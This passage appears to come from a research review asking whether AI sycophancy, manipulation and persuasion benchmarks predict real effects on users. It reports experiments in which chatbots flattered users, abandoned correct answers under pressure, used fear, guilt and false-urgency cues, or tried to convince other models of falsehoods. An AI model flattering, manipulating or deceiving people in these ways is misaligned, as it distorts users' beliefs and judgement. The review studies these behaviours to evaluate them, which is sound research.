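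They found a similar problem with the instruction that tells a model how to format its answer. Moving it from the objection to the question raised caving by 19.0 points in one small model and lowered it by 7.8 points in another, on the same 36 multiple-choice questions. This detail could change which of two models looks worse. The effect was smaller in SycEval's own open-ended format, where moving the instruction lowered caving by 5.1 points in one model and made no meaningful difference in another.

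SycEval scores also depend on which model acts as judge. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated part of SycEval with 400 questions and had two models judge the same exchanges. GPT-4o flagged 93 as sycophantic and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40, but they both flagged only 29 of the same ones. Such noise could hide a real link between SycEval scores and user outcomes.

### Which kinds of sycophancy people like

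About three-quarters of the experts in Ye and colleagues' survey believed that users prefer sycophantic replies. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, found that this depends on the kind of sycophancy. They developed a questionnaire in three studies with 877 people, who read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The final version has eight items in three groups, or facets:

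- *Uncritical agreement* is supporting the user's view without questioning it.
- *Obsequiousness* is excessive flattery and eagerness to please.
- *Excitement* is enthusiasm about the conversation.

In the second and third studies, with 291 and 295 people, researchers instructed chatbots either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Readers easily noticed the difference. In the second study, their overall ratings of the two chatbots were 2.32 standard deviations apart. The table shows each facet's correlation with readers' opinions of the chatbot, with the second study's figure first.

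| | Trust | Intention to use | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 | −0.27, −0.33 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Whole scale | −0.08, −0.11 | −0.01, −0.01 | −0.11, −0.11 |

Readers liked excitement, disliked obsequiousness and were indifferent to uncritical agreement. The total score adds the three together, so it barely predicts trust, even though two of its parts do. A benchmark that combines several kinds of sycophancy into one score could also hide opposite effects.

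These correlations could partly reflect a general dislike of the chatbot, because the same people rated its behaviour and said how much they trusted it. They also observed the conversations rather than taking part, and people may find flattery more pleasant when it is directed at them.

Rehani and colleagues also had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations and concluded that automated raters can do what human raters do. The models reliably told the two kinds of chatbot apart, but rated them much further apart than people did, especially for excitement. In the second study, people gave the sycophantic chatbot 3.93 out of 5 for excitement and the challenging one 3.51, while GPT-4 gave them 4.92 and 2.76. A developer relying on GPT-4 would expect users to notice a large difference in a quality that people like, but users would probably notice only a small one.

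### Effects on conviction and willingness to apologise

User outcomes include people's views of their own conduct as well as their opinions of a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how sycophantic replies affect those views of conduct. Myra Cheng also led the work on ELEPHANT.

The researchers scored 11 models on how often they affirmed what a user had done. On Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed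 it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial products do, and the other did not.

After the live chat, people who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points (about 25%) more "in the right" on a scale from 1 to 7. They were also 0.49 points (about 10%) less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where ratings of being in the right were 2.04 and 1.53 points higher and willingness to make amends was 1.45 and 1.03 points lower. Of the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% in the non-sycophantic condition contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic one.

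These experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's endorsement changes how people judge a conflict. They were large, the researchers registered their analyses in advance, and the result held for both real and imagined conflicts. But Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, without a neutral condition, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. The experiments do not establish that the sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves than they would have been without a conversation.

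The steered conditions also probably differed more than two products a buyer might choose between, as is common with steering. If so, the choice of product would have a smaller effect than the one measured.

One of the experiments also varied the chatbot's style. People's judgement of the conflict did not differ detectably between a warm, human-like reply and a neutral, machine-like one that made the same point. A test that scored only tone would therefore not have measured what changed their judgement.

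### Effects on political attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a condition (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also made people more likely to think themselves better than average (PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). The college in the first section has a similar worry, that students overrate their own work.

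Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy that usually occur together, validating language and one-sided facts. According to Ye and colleagues, validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more and think better of it, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A benchmark score for praise might therefore predict whether people enjoy a chatbot but not whether it changes their political views.

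The increase in extremity seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which a sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices closer together. This was probably because the chatbot also gave them information. People who discuss gun control have usually heard the main arguments already, so a selection of facts that favours their side may only strengthen their view. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, a sycophancy score cannot predict changes in belief without some information about what users already know.

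### Confidence without discovery

Batista and Griffiths explain how a chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose someone has seen some evidence, d₀, and forms a hypothesis, h*. An unbiased source would supply the next piece of evidence, d₁, regardless of that hypothesis. A sycophantic chatbot instead picks an example that fits it. The person doesn't know this and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule as if the evidence were independent:

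p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Batista and Griffiths then average over all the hypotheses people might start with and all the examples they would receive. The chance of receiving a given example is the same as the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

As a group, people get no closer to the truth, but each person becomes surer of their own hypothesis because the chatbot keeps showing them examples that fit it. Even someone who reasons perfectly becomes surer if they wrongly believe the examples are unbiased.

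To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another set from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might receive 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

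With an ordinary chatbot that had no instructions about which numbers to choose, only 5.9% of people found the rule, yet average confidence rose by 5.4 points. Results were similar when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm people's guesses, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points. When people saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The effects on confidence were large and clear, but the evidence on discovery is more mixed. When the chatbot was told to contradict people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, which was not significantly more than with the confirming chatbot.

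In another version, the researchers told the chatbot to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent. This chatbot would probably have scored worst on a flattery benchmark, but 11.8% of its users found the rule, twice the rate for the ordinary chatbot. With about 100 people per version, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that flattery was what kept users from finding the rule.

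SycEval could not have detected the problem either, because the harm came from which examples the ordinary chatbot selected. The chatbot did not abandon a correct answer, and all its examples could be consistent with the true rule. A benchmark would have to check whether a model's examples change with the user's stated hypothesis to predict this harm.

The task was abstract and took about five minutes. People testing a belief about their health or marriage have other sources of evidence and may be much harder to persuade.

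### The same chatbots in benchmarks and user studies

Each of these experiments measures how a chatbot's behaviour affects users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also tested their chatbots on published benchmarks to compare the scores with the effects on users. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, including a baseline with no special instructions. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy first and correct users directly, the "soft-sycophantic" one to affirm users before raising any concern, and the "hard-sycophantic" one to agree even when the user was wrong.

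In the first user study, 200 people each had three short discussions with one of the chatbots. The topics were content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the second, 198 other people each drafted two emails, asked a chatbot for feedback at least twice and revised the drafts themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the emails with no information about which chatbot the writer had used.

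| | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmarks** | | | | |
| Validated the user (ELEPHANT) | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Accepted the user's framing (ELEPHANT) | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Told both sides of a conflict they were not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Correct after repeated pressure (TruthfulQA) | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
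| Correct without pressure (MMLU-Pro) | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| **User studies** | | | | |
| Discussions after which opinions changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions after which opinions were stronger | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Discussions after which confidence was lower | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average improvement in emails, on a scale from 0 to 5 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

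The benchmarks mostly put the four chatbots in the same order. An exception was a test of whether a chatbot gives more positive feedback when users say they like a piece of work. The baseline did so in 94.7% of comparisons, the soft version in 91.6% and the hard version in 90.4%. On this kind of feedback, which is close to the college's purpose, telling the model to be sycophantic did not make it more sycophantic than usual.

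The instructions had a very large effect on accuracy under pressure, but Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the final quality of their emails. The scores may not predict these outcomes, or the studies may have been too small to detect a difference.

### How much the user studies could detect

For opinion change, a rough calculation shows what the study could find. People had 597 discussions, or about 149 per chatbot, and changed their opinion in about 37% of them. The smallest difference between two chatbots that a study of this size would detect 80% of the time is about:

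2.8 × √(2 × 0.37 × 0.63 / 149) = 0.16

That is 16 percentage points, for example 37% against 53%. The real threshold is higher, because each person contributed up to three discussions and the researchers corrected for making several comparisons. They would probably have missed a difference of ten percentage points in how often chatbots changed people's minds.

The measure is also poor at detecting sycophancy because it ignores the direction of change. If a sycophantic chatbot hardens one person's view and an objective chatbot softens another's, both count as a change of opinion. Compared with the baseline, the objective chatbot moved people 0.36 points on a five-point scale towards disagreeing with the statement under discussion. Honest criticism could explain this if most people began by agreeing, but Naveed and Fain caution that the shift was not necessarily away from a person's original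 view. Opinions also grew stronger less often with the objective chatbot (19.0% of discussions, against 28.3% for the baseline). Rathje and colleagues' results would predict a difference in this direction, but it was too small for this study to detect reliably.

The type of chatbot may also have affected people's confidence in their opinions. The odds of losing confidence were about five times as high after talking to the objective chatbot as after talking to the baseline. However, the interval is wide (1.9 to 13.6), and the overall test across the four chatbots narrowly missed significance after correction. People who talked to the two sycophantic versions also lost confidence somewhat more often than those who talked to the baseline, which is hard to explain if sycophancy steadily protects confidence.

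The evidence against a large effect is better for writing quality. When scores were adjusted for people's first drafts, the objective chatbot's users scored 0.03 points higher than the baseline's, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.18. The intervals for the two sycophantic versions were similar, so a difference from the baseline of more than about 0.2 points on the five-point scale is unlikely. But the baseline's feedback improved emails by only 0.29 points, so the objective chatbot's feedback could be as much as 60% more helpful without the study detecting it.

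The emails were also an easy task. Almost two-thirds of the participants called their English writing advanced, and false praise could do little harm in a complaint about the wrong headphones. It could do more harm to a student who believes that a weak argument is strong.

Both studies also differed from TruthfulQA, the benchmark with the widest range of scores, in which a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a factual question. The studies' discussions concerned policies on which reasonable people disagree, and the emails had no single right version. Naveed and Fain's results are therefore weak evidence about whether chatbots that give in to pressure leave users with false beliefs. Researchers could test this by having people argue with the same four chatbots about factual questions.

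With only four chatbots, even a perfect match between the tasks would have left the correlation between score and outcome very uncertain.

### The accuracy–approval gap

The clearest result in Naveed and Fain's user studies was that people rated the objective version of the chatbot lower than the baseline. After the discussions, they scored it 0.78 points lower for respecting their viewpoint, 0.64 points lower for satisfaction and 0.52 points lower for trust, all on five-point scales. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy–approval gap, because users least liked the chatbot that was best at holding on to correct answers.

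The ratings did not keep rising with sycophancy. Accuracy under pressure fell from 59.6% for the baseline to 8.7% for the hard version, but people rated the two about equally. Someone who compared only the objective and baseline versions would wrongly expect users to prefer an even more sycophantic chatbot. A company could probably make its model accept far fewer false claims than the hard version does without losing any approval.

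The study did not establish that users dislike accuracy, although the name of the gap suggests it. Users rated the chatbots after discussing opinions, not after the test in which accuracy differed. The objective version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise, be brief and not soften its corrections. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have objected to its manner rather than to being corrected. If so, a model that disagreed more tactfully could close much of the gap.

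### Why the results on trust conflict

Other experiments have found that sycophancy raises trust, lowers it or does either depending on tone.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either moved towards the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and was either complimentary or neutral in tone. When the chatbot was complimentary, people found it less authentic if it moved towards their opinion than if it presented both sides (3.55 against 4.03 out of 7), but when it was neutral in tone, they found it more authentic if it moved towards their opinion (4.09 against 3.71). People who found their chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. Sun and Wang suggest that agreement and compliments together make people suspicious.

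In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) had people answer factual questions using either a deliberately sycophantic chatbot or standard ChatGPT. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot trusted it less, as measured by both their own reports and whether they chose to keep using it.

| Study | What the sycophantic chatbot did | Comparison | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsed the user's side of a personal conflict | Disapproved of the user's actions | About 6–9% higher |
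| Naveed and Fain | Agreed with and validated the user's political opinions | Baseline chatbot | No detectable difference |
| Sun and Wang | Adopted the user's opinion of driverless cars | Balanced chatbot | Lower with compliments and higher without, through perceived authenticity |
| Carro | Gave sycophantic answers to factual questions | Standard ChatGPT | Lower |

The studies disagree partly because they compared sycophantic chatbots with different alternatives. Cheng and colleagues used a disapproving chatbot, and most people dislike disapproval. Users also trusted Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot, which challenged them, less than the baseline. But that baseline was itself sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views more than 70% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot seems to gain trust over one that criticises the user, but little over an ordinary chatbot that is already fairly agreeable.

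Whether users can recognise a mistake probably matters too. A participant in Carro's experiment could check a factual answer and discover that the chatbot was unreliable, but someone describing a quarrel with a sister has no similar way to check the response, and the chatbot has heard only one side. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

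The evidence that compliments reverse the effect of agreement is weaker. Sun and Wang's interaction was only just significant (p = 0.033) and smaller than the effect they designed the study to detect. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for being complimentary and friendly, and the neutral ones 4.81. Agreement also made people less irritated and defensive, which was associated with higher trust, so a loss of authenticity did not necessarily lower trust overall. Still, a reversal would fit Rehani and colleagues' finding that readers distrust obsequious chatbots, and a larger experiment with a stronger contrast in tone would be worthwhile.

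More trust can be good or bad for the college. Students may believe unearned praise if they trust a flattering chatbot, or ignore useful criticism if they distrust a blunt one. A sycophancy score would be more useful if researchers knew whether it predicts trust in wrong replies. None of these four experiments measured that directly.

### Which scores have support for which outcomes

The best-supported link is between how often a chatbot endorses users' actions and how people judge their own conduct. Cheng and colleagues measured endorsement in commercial models and then showed that changing it affects how convinced people are that they are right and how willing they are to repair a conflict. The outcomes were mostly intentions people reported straight after a conversation, and nobody has checked whether users of commercial models with higher endorsement rates are more convinced. But someone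 choosing a chatbot for personal advice has reason to prefer one with a low endorsement rate.

Experiments also provide good evidence that one-sided information makes people more extreme or more confident. Few benchmarks measure how one-sided a model's answers are, however, because most of the research Ye and colleagues reviewed concerns open agreement. ELEPHANT's framing score comes fairly close to measuring this, because a model that accepts the user's assumptions will often leave out facts that contradict them. No experiment has compared that score with changes in users' confidence or attitudes across several products.

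Scores for caving under pressure, such as SycEval's regressive rate, might predict whether users keep false beliefs. A person who insists on the wrong dose of a medicine until the chatbot agrees is in more danger than one whose chatbot keeps disagreeing. This link is plausible but untested, because the direct comparison with users measured other outcomes. The combined SycEval rate is a worse guide, because it also penalises models for accepting a correction when the user is right.

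Praise and enthusiasm are better guides to whether people enjoy a chatbot than to whether it changes their beliefs, and even enjoyment depends on the kind of praise. The college therefore has no strong support for using the flattery score as it does. Rathje and colleagues' result on self-ratings is a reason to worry about students, but their chatbots did more than praise people, and no one has tested whether the excess praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues measured makes students overrate their essays. The college could test this by giving each student one of two versions of a chatbot, which make the same criticisms and differ only in how much they praise, and then asking students to predict their marks.

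## Manipulation and persuasion scores and belief change

A manipulative or persuasive chatbot, unlike a sycophantic one, moves users towards a view that somebody else has chosen. This makes the user outcome fairly easy to define. Researchers can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation and check whether their beliefs moved in the intended direction. The behaviour is harder to define, because a test could score either how often a model tries to manipulate people or how often it succeeds.

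### Attempts and effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) separates a model's propensity to manipulate from its *efficacy*, meaning how much it changes what people believe or do. A benchmark can measure propensity from transcripts alone, but measuring efficacy requires human participants.

Akbulut and colleagues connect each measure with a kind of harm. They define manipulation as getting around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts, and rational persuasion as offering evidence the person can examine. *Process harm* is the wrong done by the attempt to manipulate, even if the user ignores it. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt works and the resulting change leaves the user worse off.

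Someone who objects to manipulation as such can therefore use a propensity score directly, as long as the judge recognises manipulation correctly. Others need to know how manipulation affects people. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A propensity score is useful to a regulator applying that rule only to the extent that it predicts those effects. Akbulut and colleagues hoped that it might predict them, because developers could then estimate a model's manipulative impact before release from its behaviour alone.

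### The experiments

Nine studies covered every combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 participants in total. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and gave their opinion again. About a third learned by turning over flip cards, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. Both the cards and the chatbot favoured one side, so the studies compared the chatbot with one-sided reading rather than neutral information.

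The chatbot had a hidden goal in both of its versions. Under *explicit steering*, the prompt told it to use particular manipulative cues. Under *non-explicit steering*, the prompt gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. An LLM judge then looked for eight cues in the replies:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- "othering and maligning", which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
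- casting doubt on the user's environment, such as the news media
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers measured belief change in two ways. If participants started on the chatbot's side or exactly in the middle, their belief counted as strengthened when they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. If they started on the opposite side, their belief counted as flipped when they crossed the midpoint. Participants could then act on their final view.

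| Subject | Belief | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Support for a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Division of an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Consult a financial adviser | Invest a bonus in the chosen way |
| Health | Preference between two food supplements | Consult a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

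The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as the researchers told participants afterwards. No one could come to real harm, so these outcomes are only a proxy for outcome harm. They also include people whom the chatbot persuaded with good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive" efficacy.

### More manipulation, little extra effect

In the policy studies, explicit instructions raised the share of replies with at least one manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. The table shows the percentage of people who experienced each outcome, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

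| Outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Sought advice | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
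| **Health** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Sought advice | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy topics, both versions of the chatbot changed beliefs and won signatures significantly more often than the flip cards did, although the difference in donations could be due to chance. But the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes, whereas the cue rates alone would have led us to expect the explicitly steered version to be far more effective.

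The extra manipulation may still have had an effect. The difference in flipped beliefs was about 3 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of −3 to 9. At the top of that range, the effect of the added cues would be more than half that of replacing flip cards with the less manipulative chatbot. The explicitly steered version also had a larger effect on all twelve outcomes in the table, though some differences were only a fraction of a point and many of the same people contributed to several outcomes. A small effect is quite plausible, but it would be far smaller than the threefold difference in cue rates.

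Participants in the policy studies hardly noticed the difference between the versions. They rated the explicitly steered chatbot 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness and 3.50 for balance, and the other 4.25 and 3.70. A company that relied on user feedback to detect manipulation would have had very little evidence of it.

Explicit steering sometimes made a difference in finance and health. It strengthened beliefs about investments more often than non-explicit steering did (49% against 42%), and in health it had a larger effect on both measures of belief. The less manipulative health chatbot strengthened beliefs less often than the flip cards did.

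It is unclear whether manipulative cues caused these differences. Akbulut and colleagues had validated their judge only on policy conversations, so they did not count cues in the other two subjects. The prompts also seem to have affected how well the chatbot conversed about health. On that subject, participants rated the non-explicitly steered version 2.78 out of 5 for being knowledgeable and the explicitly steered one 3.32, whereas both scored above 4 on policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have restricted it to the information in its instructions and so made it repetitive. The explicit prompt may have partly overcome this. The health flip cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually convincing.

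The subject mattered more than steering did. Compared with the flip cards, explicit steering multiplied the odds of strengthening a belief by 4.76 in finance, 1.46 in policy and 1.04 in health. A manipulation test limited to policy topics would have poorly predicted the same model's effect on investors.

Indian participants also responded differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, they were more willing to commit money even though their beliefs strengthened less often. The researchers combined the conditions for these comparisons, so the results don't show whether the chatbot's advantage over flip cards varied by country.

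### Cues that may work against each other

The overall cue rate may have predicted so little partly because it combines cues with opposite effects. Akbulut and colleagues compared policy conversations with and without a given cue. Disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on the user's environment were associated with more belief change, while appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. These results come from a corrected version of the paper, which the researchers issued after they found an error in how they had filtered the data.

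The correlations are exploratory, and some of the significant ones could be flukes because the researchers tested many combinations of cue and outcome without adjusting for the number of tests. The researchers also didn't control when the chatbot used each cue. If it appealed to guilt mainly when a user was resisting, guilt would appear to backfire even if it had no effect. To measure each cue's effect, researchers would have to assign cues at random, with one version of the chatbot that appeals only to guilt and another that only disparages out-groups.

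If the pattern is real, though, developers who train a model to stop appealing to fear and guilt would improve its propensity score but might also make it slightly more persuasive.

Errors by the judge could also have hidden a relationship. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples labelled by experts, but it matched human raters on only 57.3% of a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. In a small further check, experts' agreement with the judge was weak (an alpha of 0.15), and their agreement with lay raters was no better than chance. People do not agree on which borderline replies are manipulative, which is a problem even for someone who cares only about process harm.

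The increase from 8.8% to 30.3% is too large for borderline cases to explain, but it is between two prompts for one model. Akbulut and colleagues did not compare different models, so their study cannot show whether the model with the lowest cue rate is also the one that changes users' minds least.

### Nine tests of persuasion, nine rankings

Many automated tests try to score success at persuasion rather than propensity, usually with a language model standing in for the person. If these tests measured one underlying ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published methods to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models.

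| Test | What the model has to do | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in the person's stated intention |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Change in the other model's stated view |
| Rationale | Justify preferring one argument to another | An LLM judge's comparison with a GPT-4 answer |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant simulated person into something harmless | An LLM judge's rating |
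| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | A model trained on people's judgements |
| False Claim | Convince another model of a falsehood | How often it repeats the falsehood |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist asking for money | Dollars donated |
| MakeMeSay | Get another model to say a secret word without noticing | Share of games won |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a group | Shift in the group's answers |

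The tests' rankings of the models agreed only weakly. The main analysis leaves out Mislead Debate because its scores were unreliable. Across the other eight tests, the average rank correlation was 0.25 (interval 0.00 to 0.50), and correcting for noise raised it only to 0.29. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Agreement was worst among the five most advanced models, where it matters most to regulators, with an average correlation of zero.

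The first five tests in the table, which Dementaviciute and colleagues class as rational persuasion, agreed moderately with one another (0.56). The three reliable manipulation tests did not agree with each other (0.03) or with the rest. Eight tests are too few to be sure of this division, but it fits an earlier comparison they cite, in which six models' manipulation rankings barely correlated across six environments (0.055).

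Refusals explain part of the disagreement. The researchers scored refused attempts as zero, the same as failed ones. Claude Fable 5.1 always refused to play MakeMeSay. It ranked in the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests, but in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion. Leaving out open refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

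Models can also decline less openly. In the False Claim test, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the falsehood in 64% of the paragraphs that were supposed to argue for it. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across all models. Scoring only the paragraphs that argued as instructed raised the test's average correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

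A low manipulation score can therefore mean that a model is bad at manipulating or that it usually declines to. The difference may not matter to a parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager, but it should matter to a security team, because someone who gets round the safeguards of a model that usually declines may get a very capable manipulator. The score also doesn't measure propensity in Akbulut and colleagues' sense, because the model is instructed to persuade in all of these tests, and a model that obeys might never manipulate anyone without such an instruction.

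Agreement between two persuasion tests can also mislead, because more capable models could simply do better on both. The Subjective Opinion ranking correlated more strongly with a measure of general capability (0.90) than with any other persuasion test.

### Checking persuasion tests against people

Dementaviciute and colleagues argue that human validation cannot settle whether these scores measure a single ability. Researchers have validated only some of the methods against people, and found strong agreement for tests that score arguments but mixed agreement for tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour. The results of human experiments also vary with the model, the design of the conversation and the subject, so an automated test has no single human result to match.

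This is a good argument against looking for a single general persuasiveness score, and the large differences between finance, policy and health in the DeepMind study support it. But a buyer or regulator usually has a narrower question. Researchers could have several models argue for the same harmless falsehoods with real people, and check whether the models that score highest on False Claim leave the most people believing those falsehoods. That would validate the score for one use, which is all the professional standards for testing require. Riskier kinds of manipulation are harder to check because it would be unethical to deceive people in ways that could hurt them.

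Existing checks tend to be small or indirect. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated clients with real ones using 50 conversations from five people. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) introduced PersuasionBench, an older and more ambitious attempt. The benchmark uses pairs of tweets that the same company posted within 45 days of each other, with similar content but different numbers of likes. Models had to pick the more popular tweet or rewrite the less popular one. Without examples, GPT-4o picked correctly about 57% of the time, barely better than chance, while a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on such data reached about 80%.

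Singh and colleagues then used data from human studies to test whether this skill carried over. One set came from an Anthropic experiment in which people read arguments and reported whether they had changed their minds, and another came from users' feedback on automatically written social media captions. The researchers reported that their trained model matched or beat GPT-4 on new tasks of this kind, and concluded that persuasive ability transfers well between settings.

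The check was weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the models only predicted how people had reacted to existing texts. This is evidence that a model can forecast reactions, but it can't show that a model with a higher PersuasionBench score changes more minds, because the participants read nothing that the tested models wrote. Likes are also a strange measure of persuasion, since people can like a tweet they already agree with.

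### Properties that did track persuasion

Better evidence comes from experiments that measured belief change for many models and prompts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. On average across versions, the chatbot moved people by 9.4 points.

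| Change to the model | Additional effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 points |
| The same, among models fully trained by their developers | 0.3 points (95% interval −1.2 to 1.9) |
| Information about the user | 0.4 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict belief change | 2.3 points for open-source models, 0.6 for developers' own |

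Model size is a poor guide to how persuasive a commercial chatbot is. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Some well-known persuasion techniques, including appeals to the user's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

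Persuasion did rise with information density, the number of claims a fact-checker could verify or refute. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among models fully trained by their developers. A benchmark could measure information density fairly easily, because GPT-4o's claim counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

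In the study in the table's last row, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind, then used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. In open-source models, the chosen replies changed people's minds more. Few automated persuasion scores have passed a test this direct, in which researchers use the score to change a chatbot's behaviour and then measure the effect on new people. The gain was much smaller for developers' own models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much, which would be another case of restriction of range.

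A second set of experiments found an even closer relationship between the number of claims and persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The AI models changed opinions more than every human group. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.94, and the usual calculation gives an interval of about 0.82 to 0.98, even with so few conditions.

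That figure probably overstates how useful the measure is for choosing between products, because the conditions ranged from ordinary people typing short messages to AI models making about 37 claims per conversation. Two commercial chatbots would usually be much closer together. Conversations with more claims also differ in other ways, such as having longer messages. When the researchers limited an AI model to the speed and message length of human debaters, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as debaters who had practised against it. That result is consistent with the number of claims driving persuasion, but the limits also changed length and speed. In a separate analysis, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.

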